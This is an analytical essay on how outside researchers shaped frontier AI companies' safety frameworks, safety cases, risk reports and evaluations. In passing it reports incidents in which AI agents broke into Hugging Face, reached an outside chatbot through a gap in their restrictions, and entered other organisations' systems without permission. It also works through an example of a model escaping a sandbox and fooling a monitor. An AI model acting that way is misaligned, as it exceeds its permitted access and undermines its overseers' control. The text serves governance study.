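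Anthropic also consulted the researchers preparing a RAND report on protecting model weights when it developed its security commitments. It wrote that government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States had shaped its approach as well.

The network account also has a weakness, because almost any outcome fits it. It would be more convincing with details of who contributed what. On the available evidence, METR and Christiano probably contributed more to the general design than any other outside group, and their influence is clearest in the tests for self-replication. Without them, Anthropic would probably still have published some commitment in 2023 or soon after, because it had already said it would, but the commitment might have been vaguer, or weaker on self-replication. It is harder to guess what OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have done, because by then both could copy Anthropic.

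### How far outside METR was

METR was outside Anthropic in the simplest sense, since its staff did not work there, but it was close to the companies. Christiano had worked at OpenAI before he founded ARC. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karnofsky also co-led Open Philanthropy, which recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022.

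A man who helped METR word its proposal was married to the president of Anthropic, the first company to adopt such a policy, and had helped run a major funder of METR's parent organisation. These ties do not show that a family or financial interest changed the proposal or Anthropic's policy. METR also criticised the status quo and proposed conditions under which its friends' companies would have to stop work, which it would be unlikely to do if it were writing only to please them.

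The ties matter more for what other researchers can learn from the case. Anthropic took advice from people its leaders knew, who shared their fear of catastrophic risks and had already tested the company's model. A researcher with an equally good proposal but no such connections should expect to wait longer for a hearing, or not to get one.

### How the policies spread

The Seoul summit did not prompt Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's, which came out months earlier. Both companies could see a reason to have one, and once Anthropic had published, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had an example to work from. In its framework, OpenAI acknowledges other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and links to METR's page rather than Anthropic's. This shows that someone at OpenAI knew of METR's proposal by December 2023. Google DeepMind's testing schedule, which uses three-month intervals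 and intervals in effective compute, seems more likely to have come from Anthropic. But METR had also published sample wording for each component, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind may both have drawn on that.

However, governments were already pressing companies before the Seoul summit. In July 2023, several developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In October, the British government published guidance on "responsible capability scaling" ahead of its own AI summit. OpenAI told that summit it was developing a Preparedness Framework and linked the work to its July commitments, according to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. Dragan and colleagues borrowed the British government's phrase, writing that Google DeepMind's framework "follows the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". The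 timing of that framework also suggests government influence. Google DeepMind published it four days before the Seoul summit, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it there.

METR had discussed RSPs with officials as well as companies, and the British government then promoted a similar scheme to developers. Anthropic welcomed this and wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. A developer that has already limited itself has an interest in its competitors doing the same.

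The idea became an international commitment at the AI Seoul Summit, where signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also calls for internal accountability and for transparency towards outsiders, including governments. It includes all five of METR's components in some form. Through this text, governments pushed companies towards a design that METR had helped develop, so the idea's appeal and the pressure at Seoul were not fully separate causes.

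The publication dates still help to tell them apart. Of the twelve companies with frameworks by December 2025, three had published before the Seoul summit and nine published afterwards (Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA). Six of the nine published within about a week of each other in February 2025, around the next summit, in Paris. This timing makes it unlikely that the merits of the idea were enough to persuade the nine companies.

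All twelve companies that METR lists as having published a framework were among the twenty that had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025. Magic, a start-up, may be a partial exception, because it had a policy early on but joined the signatories late. The other eight signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no framework on METR's list, and nobody appears to have penalised them for it.

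The frameworks published after Seoul are also less complete on average. The three early adopters' frameworks include all nine elements that METR checks for, as do those of Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The other six later frameworks each lack at least one, and Cohere's has only four. Cohere's policy addresses risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs and sets no capability thresholds. METR counted the versions current in 2025, after the early adopters had revised theirs, and some of the elements it counted may be weak. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if the early adopters mostly wanted a framework and some of the later ones mostly needed to publish something.

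The promise OpenAI made at Seoul seems to have changed little for the company at first. OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), its report to the February 2025 summit, still described the limit on further development that it had set in December 2023. A company that already had a framework could satisfy the new commitment largely by citing that framework.

Similar ideas have since appeared in China. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess safety before release and to keep testing afterwards. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI proposed a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues describe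 governments in several regions as independently reaching similar conclusions. If they are right, that would suggest something like an RSP was coming even without METR. But Anthropic's policy had been public for almost two years by mid-2025, so even a government that worked out the details alone had an example to look at.

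## Which later research proposals entered the safety frameworks?

Outside researchers were proposing what safety frameworks should contain before most companies had one. They wanted developers to state how much risk they would accept, to argue in writing that a model is safe enough, and to set up internal audit. They also wanted outsiders to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and pointed to industries such as aviation that had managed deadly risks for decades. Of these proposals, companies have since included written safety arguments the most in their documents, but they have included hardly any numerical limits on risk.

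### The expert survey of 2023

Several of these ideas were popular with experts before the first framework came out. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts at AI companies, universities and civil-society groups for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), and 51 of the 92 they contacted replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 of the survey's statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. For each of five practices, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly: assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, having third parties audit models, restricting how people may use models, and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

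The respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the 41 experts who didn't reply may have been less supportive. Still, most of the respondents' favourite proposals entered the frameworks. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that all twelve included safeguards on deployed models, nine gave a schedule for evaluations, and only seven committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing.

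Proposals for third-party audits have fared worse. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets laws in California and the EU. The framework includes outside evaluations among the extra evidence the company considers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, which falls well short of auditing every model.

It is hard to credit the survey with any of this, because some respondents worked for AI companies and METR had already tested GPT-4 and Claude. The survey mostly recorded a consensus that was already forming. Its clearest later use is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a scorecard that graded companies partly on practices the survey had found experts supported.

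### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. American aviation rules allow at most one chance in a billion per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

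Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first set a risk threshold, then use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. To connect the two kinds of threshold, the company needs a risk model, which maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will let its model add at most one chance in a thousand per year to the probability of a major biological attack. Its risk model assumes that 50 people a year would try. For small probabilities, the added risk is roughly 50 times the increase in each person's chance of success:

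50 × increase ≤ 0.001, so increase ≤ 0.00002

The company therefore needs safeguards once the model raises each person's chance by more than one in 50,000. If its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts, it can tolerate an increase a hundred times larger, or one in 500. The capability threshold is whatever laboratory skill would give a novice that much help.

But if 500 people would try instead of 50, the company's limits are ten times too high. Koessler and colleagues' main objection to their own proposal is that nobody has a good estimate of that number. They add that a company might produce artificially low estimates to stay under its limit, and that somebody has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits. The advantage of choosing a limit in advance is that it makes it harder for a company to justify whatever risk its newest model poses. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform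 decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve, and that regulators have the most legitimacy to set them.

OpenAI's 2026 document defines severe harm but doesn't complete the risk threshold by giving a probability at which the risk of that harm becomes unacceptable. The definition includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures almost certainly came from California's law, since that law uses the same ones and OpenAI wrote the document partly to comply with it.

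OpenAI's wording on cyberattacks also probably comes from the EU's code of practice. OpenAI writes that its system of tiers "incorporates risk estimates and other suitable metrics". The code, which METR excerpts, lets companies define tiers with "risk estimates, and/or other suitable metrics". The phrase is unusual enough that coincidence is unlikely, and OpenAI names the code as one of the texts it set out to satisfy.

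The idea of risk thresholds also predates the paper, which Koessler and colleagues published in June 2024. They note that British government guidance had recommended risk thresholds in 2023, and that the Seoul commitments of May 2024 allowed companies to define thresholds by estimates of risk. The paper worked out how to use risk thresholds for frontier AI, and so far companies have followed the easier half of its advice. They rely on capability thresholds, as it recommended, but mostly haven't said what level of risk those thresholds are meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, describes its "High" and "Critical" levels by the kind of harm they could lead to. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026.

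### Safety cases

When a framework uses a capability threshold, a company can usually go ahead if its testers find nothing alarming. A safety case instead requires the developer to show why the system is safe enough and to support each step of the argument with evidence. If the developer relies on tests that found nothing alarming, it must also argue that the tests were good enough to detect a problem.

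Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four categories. A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. The fourth category, meant for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

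An argument from control for a training run might have as its main claim that the model will not harm anyone outside the company while it trains. Two claims would support it, that the model cannot leave its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and that a monitor would catch it if it did. Suppose tests suggest that the sandbox fails in one run out of 100 and the monitor misses one escape out of 20. If the failures are independent, an unnoticed escape should happen in one run out of 2,000. But a model clever enough to break the sandbox may also be clever enough to fool the monitor every time, which would make the figure one in 100. Because the safety case sets out the claims separately, a reviewer can see that the lower estimate depends on the failures being independent and ask for evidence that they are.

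Researchers had applied the idea to training as well as release from the start. Clymer and colleagues wrote about decisions to train and deploy AI systems, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024) included training and fine-tuning in the development a company should be able to justify.

Companies borrowed at least some of this openly. When Anthropic sketched how safety cases for its own future models might look, it used the definition from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government research body, and credited the institute. That definition follows a British defence standard almost word for word. Anthropic's researchers stressed that they were offering only outlines. A full safety case could run to hundreds of pages, and ideally it would put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, which would link it to risk thresholds.

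The idea then entered the frameworks in several forms. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes Anthropic's 2025 policy, which called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. In its May 2026 document, OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification might stop holding. The EU code calls for both in nearly the same words, so it is again the most likely immediate source. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Like a safety case, this makes the developer bear some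 of the burden of proving that a model is safe.

OpenAI made the strongest statement so far in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, writing that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, which often involve acting on a computer, so it can do damage before release. OpenAI added that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, which it called "an aspirational north star" because AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a reactor.

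*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the fullest account of what OpenAI wants in this documentation. The safety case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, how it contains it, and how it monitors it. Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the people running the training must answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. Leaders answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and auditors must get enough access to check its claims.

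These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and leave out the use of models inside the company and by customers. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the full version "a good aspirational list" but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Specialists also have no settled view of what a good safety case looks like. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate over frontier safety cases as nascent and propose to rethink their foundations.

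OpenAI has since reported putting at least part of the plan into practice. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released. The Insider reports in a Russian-language article, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, that every research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. OpenAI also says that the first outside assessments of models in training will complement its safety cases, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

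The research doesn't explain why this happened when it did. The main papers were two years old by September 2026, but two incidents were recent. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September a model in training had reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its restrictions. OpenAI paused training after both incidents. Some new safety procedure was probably inevitable even without the research.

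The research may explain the form that procedure took. OpenAI chose an argument with evidence, a dissent and a reply rather than an ordinary checklist. It attributes the idea to other safety-critical industries. Its staff seem more likely to have learned of it from people working on AI safety, who had been discussing safety cases for years by 2026, than directly from aviation or nuclear power. An internal draft from before July could show whether OpenAI was already planning to use safety cases.

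### Internal audit and compliance reviews

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first released in 2023, Schuett argued that company boards need their own source of information about risk. In a bank, the teams that take risks also manage them, and separate risk staff challenge those teams. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board, so a chief executive who wants to launch a product can't easily suppress their findings. The auditors could also take reports from whistleblowers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has also argued for this kind of risk governance at AI companies.

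Companies have adopted rather little of it. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for involving internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. METR found accountability provisions in every framework, but it counted any stated intention to arrange oversight. Google DeepMind has safety councils and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but these committees advise managers, whereas an internal auditor reports on managers to the board. OpenAI's September guidelines come closer to internal audit because they let the board's safety committee and auditors see the safety cases, though only executives hold vetoes.

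A third-party compliance review checks only whether a company did what its framework requires. If the framework calls for tests every three months, the reviewer asks for the dates and results. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass easily. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues set out the options, including who could do the review, what they could see and how much they could publish. They expected reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money and create security risks.

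In October 2024, seven months before the paper came out, Anthropic added a commitment to its policy to commission a review of its procedural compliance roughly once a year. The paper therefore probably didn't prompt that commitment, but it may have been useful for working out the details of a review that a company had promised and nobody had yet tried.

### SaferAI's standard and its scorecard

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has made the broadest of the five proposals. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) combines practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with those AI companies already had. According to Stelling and colleagues, it asks a company to look for unfamiliar risks as well as known ones, state the maximum risk it will accept, and turn that limit into pairs of measurable indicators. For example, if a model scores above 60% on a test of planning cyberattacks,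 its safeguards might have to block 99.9% of expert attempts to misuse it. The company must use its risk model to explain why that pairing keeps the remaining risk below the limit. If it can't meet the safeguard requirement, it pauses development or deployment.

SaferAI then graded the twelve published frameworks against this standard. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and supported each of the 780 judgements with quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%.

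| Dimension | What the criteria cover | Best practices combined | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and modelling how they cause harm | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Stating the acceptable risk and turning it into measurable limits | 39% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and monitoring whether they work | 54% | 21% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what the public learns | 75% | 20% |

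The 54% figure is the most useful result for a company because every measure it counts already appears in some competitor's framework. A company can hardly call a commitment impractical if a competitor has made it. The gap is widest in governance, probably because companies can copy audit and board oversight from other industries, while the science of measuring AI risk is still young. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks.

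Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker in later versions without clear justification. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to what their competitors had released, so all of them could lower their standards together. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful to companies for their own planning than to outsiders for holding companies to account.

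The study acknowledges several limits of scoring a document. It measures adoption in text rather than in practice, and looks more for the presence of a commitment than for its quality. A company that makes precise promises and breaks them could outscore a careful company that writes vaguely. The scores also depend on judgement and the weights.

Another problem is that SaferAI wrote the standard it scores companies by, so a company with a sensible but different approach would lose points. The standard's lead author, Siméon Campos, is also an author of the scorecard. SaferAI campaigns for stronger standards too, which gives it an interest in showing that current frameworks fall short. Its reasoning is published, so a reader who disagrees with a criterion can see what each company would have scored without it. METR also found Anthropic's framework among the most complete and Cohere's the least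 complete, which partly supports SaferAI's ranking. The low scores overall are much harder to confirm, because a score such as 18% depends on what SaferAI counts as 100%.

SaferAI's influence on the frameworks is also hard to find. OpenAI's May 2026 document covers risk identification, analysis, acceptance and mitigation in roughly the order SaferAI recommends, but that order is common in risk management. The introduction credits two standards, ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, along with relevant laws, industry practice and METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. It doesn't mention SaferAI or the papers behind the other four proposals.

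### Does flexibility explain what companies adopted?

| Proposal | First detailed source | Frameworks or company texts that contain it | Wording | Evidence that research was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Koessler and colleagues, June 2024 | OpenAI, May 2026, in part | "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in damage, with no probability | Weak: the figures match California's law |
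| Safety cases | Clymer and colleagues, March 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 (since rewritten); Google DeepMind, September 2025; OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | "Affirmative case"; safety case review; "aspirational north star" | Moderate: Anthropic credits an outside definition, but OpenAI acted after incidents |
| Internal audit and risk governance | Schuett, 2023 | Parts in most frameworks; seven of twelve scored zero on internal audit | Advisory groups, safety councils and board committees | Weak: these are ordinary features of large companies |
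| Third-party compliance reviews | Homewood and colleagues, May 2025 | Anthropic, from October 2024 (since rewritten) | A roughly yearly outside review of procedural compliance | None for Anthropic's promise, which came first |
| Risk management from older industries | Campos and colleagues, February 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026, in part | Risk "identification", "analysis" and "acceptance determination" | Weak: OpenAI credits ISO, NIST and METR |

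Companies have good reason to prefer proposals that leave them room to decide. A developer that promised to add no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of some catastrophe would have to defend an estimate that nobody can make reliably, or stop work. California law has made precise promises riskier, because a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a promise to "consider" something is harder to violate. But companies also have a respectable reason for caution, since Koessler and colleagues advised them not to let such uncertain estimates determine their decisions.

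The table fits this explanation fairly well. Of the five proposals, the numerical limit has been adopted least completely, and safety cases, which a company can make as demanding as it likes, have spread furthest. METR's counts also support the explanation, since all twelve frameworks let the company update its policy but several set no conditions for halting development. Even xAI, whose framework relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, describes its numbers as thresholds that it "may utilize".

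A proposal's low cost explains less about whether companies adopted it. An internal audit team costs very little compared with a frontier training run, yet most companies still don't mention one. They may be reluctant because auditors would take some control away from managers. Meanwhile, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A serious incident seems to have made OpenAI willing to adopt costly and restrictive measures. The pattern could also be partly luck, since there are only five proposals and they differ in age.

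Competition may be another obstacle to binding numbers, because a developer that stops at its own limit can lose ground to one that has none. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on 30 November 2026 and cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, with benchmarks based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the next piece of text. Companies might accept a number like that if their competitors had to accept it too. But perplexity measures ability, so this limit would not settle how much risk of harm is acceptable.

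## How have outside evaluators changed testing and risk reporting?

In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude and concluded that neither could acquire resources and copy itself well enough to become hard to shut down. METR could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for the task) and did not test the version that OpenAI released.

Developers were slow to arrange more outside testing before release. METR's dated list of its evaluations has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024, when it reported on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. In 2024 the public record showed only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an outside evaluation organisation before release, in which Google DeepMind gave the UK AI Safety Institute minimal access. Google DeepMind also paid outside groups to test Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them switch off its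 safety filters, but some of them worked on it for only one to three days a week. Jack Clark of Anthropic called testing before release a nice idea that was very difficult to implement.

METR lists eleven evaluations that it carried out with a developer's cooperation between August 2024 and September 2026. But a developer can cooperate with a test and then ignore the result, and most evaluations leave no public record of how the developer responded. The main exception is METR's advice on gpt-oss.

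### What METR asked of OpenAI

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone could then fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, and OpenAI would have no way to withdraw it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company's staff tested for this risk before the release. They trained versions of the model to comply with unsafe requests and to do better at biology or hacking, as an attacker might, to see whether such a version would reach OpenAI's "High" threshold.

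OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review this method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the research paper, details of the training data and results from a trial on an older model, and had an hour to question the researchers. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

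METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten experts on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result could determine whether a model counted as "High".

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed problems that had inflated the scores, and reran all the models |
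| Train the attacker's version on data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to the training data |
| Show how scores change when the model gets more computing power or more attempts | Published plots, though METR found them for only one evaluation |
| State what computing power, skill and data a poorly resourced attacker would have | Defined this in the paper |
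| Separate refusals from real inability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse |
| Give clear, justified criteria for rating a model "High" | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed, but OpenAI lists the last as implemented too. When METR first asked about the criteria, OpenAI said it decides through a "holistic process". METR asked again after the paper came out, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or explain how it had set them.

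This disagreement probably explains why the totals differ. METR writes that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI's figures for all the reviewers are harder to explain. It counts 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent, and says it acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. But if METR made 17 and marked six as urgent, the other reviewers made only five, so at most 11 could have been urgent, not 12. OpenAI and METR must have grouped or labelled the items differently, so "11 of 22" is a poor measure of the reviewers' influence.

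In the model card, OpenAI explains why it rejected three urgent recommendations. One reviewer wanted every evaluation to let the model try each task several times and keep the best answer. OpenAI had partly tested this elsewhere and expected little gain. Another recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is "High", because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same information. The third was to estimate how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI said its closed models hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in questions used in testing, so the comparison would reveal little. None of the three matches METR's six recommendations, so they probably came from SecureBio or Kang.

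OpenAI also told METR why it had turned down the rest of METR's recommendations, but neither organisation has published those reasons. They would help explain why OpenAI carried out only two of the six extra evaluations METR proposed, even though it had asked for suggestions that were feasible in the time available.

The detailed record links particular changes, such as the protocols with deliberate errors, to METR's requests. It also shows that METR and OpenAI disagree about whether OpenAI met one of those requests. A thank-you in the model card would have shown only that METR had seen a draft.

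METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says that this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove one passage, which compared the published paper with the earlier draft on criteria. This leaves a gap in the record, because a comparison of drafts is close to the best possible evidence of whether advice changed a text.

There is also no sign that the advice changed OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the maliciously trained versions stayed below "High", and the company released the weights. The maliciously trained model scored below the expert baselines on ProtocolQA and on a new test of the same skill, which OpenAI had built from unpublished procedures so that no model could have seen the answers. METR and the other reviewers strengthened the evidence for the group's conclusion. They might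 have reversed it if the model had reached the expert baseline on the new test.

### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

In a risk report, a developer uses evidence to argue how large the risks from its models are. Reviewing a report differs from testing a model because the reviewer mostly checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the published version omits anything important.

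Anthropic published its first sabotage risk report in October 2025, as practice for obligations it might later have under its responsible scaling policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Holden Karnofsky, one of the four authors, had helped METR word its proposal for responsible scaling policies two years before. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. A reviewer with both versions can tell the public whether the redacted passages matter, even if it can't reveal what they contain.

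The next review provides more evidence of revision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the 11 February version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version that METR received on 3 March. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic rewrote the text during the review, which suggests that METR's comments contributed to the changes. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version. Around the same time, METR ran the four-company exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the developers.

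METR's sharpest disagreement came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. Such automation could speed up research, including research on AI itself, faster than anyone can manage the results. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk may still have been very low. METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, and again expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

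It is harder to say whether Anthropic changed the claim itself. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's comparison of the February and August reports, says that the rating for automated research "stays at 'low'", with less conviction than before. But METR had described the February rating as "very low". If both descriptions are accurate, Anthropic had raised the rating by August, and METR's objection would be an obvious reason. However, the blogger may have summarised loosely.

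In August, Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Two weeks earlier, it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems without permission. Those incidents may well have influenced the new rating more than anything a reviewer wrote.

METR then reviewed two sections of the August report on quite different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. Anthropic's comments led METR to make small wording changes and improve a point of method. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,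 thezvi wrote in a heading that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

The November review drew on much more evidence. It was part of an 11-week study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, for which the company provided staff interviews, benchmark scores for unreleased models and other internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be crossed before the danger arrives. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appeared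 to have been crossed, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood relative to its policy. He did not say whether he thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

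METR's reviews have led Anthropic to revise documents and may have led it to raise a rating. The best evidence of a change in procedure comes from Anthropic's own *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which says the company found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

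Anthropic might eventually have noticed the missing transcripts, but its first search had missed them. METR influenced Anthropic here just by asking for the records. Auditors in other industries often have a similar effect, because people check their files more carefully when an outsider is about to read them.

### From a research measure to a company forecast

METR has also given developers a way to describe how capable their models are. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR has people do a set of tasks, lets the model attempt the same ones, and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

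P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and k is 1. It would then complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that anyone can hand the model four hours of work and trust the result.

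In its original research, METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Anthropic adopted the measure in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, where it put the doubling time at roughly four months and wrote that, if the trend held, AI systems could by some point in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, a year of doubling every four months gives 128 hours, or a little over three working weeks. At METR's original rate, it gives about 52 hours.

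This is a clear case of a company adopting a research measure. Anthropic could have described its progress in many other ways, and a time horizon measured in human working time at a 50% success rate is too specific to be a coincidence. Anthropic probably would have reached a similar conclusion in the essay without METR, because it also had internal figures, such as the share of its code that Claude writes, but METR supplied a number that outsiders could understand and compare across companies.

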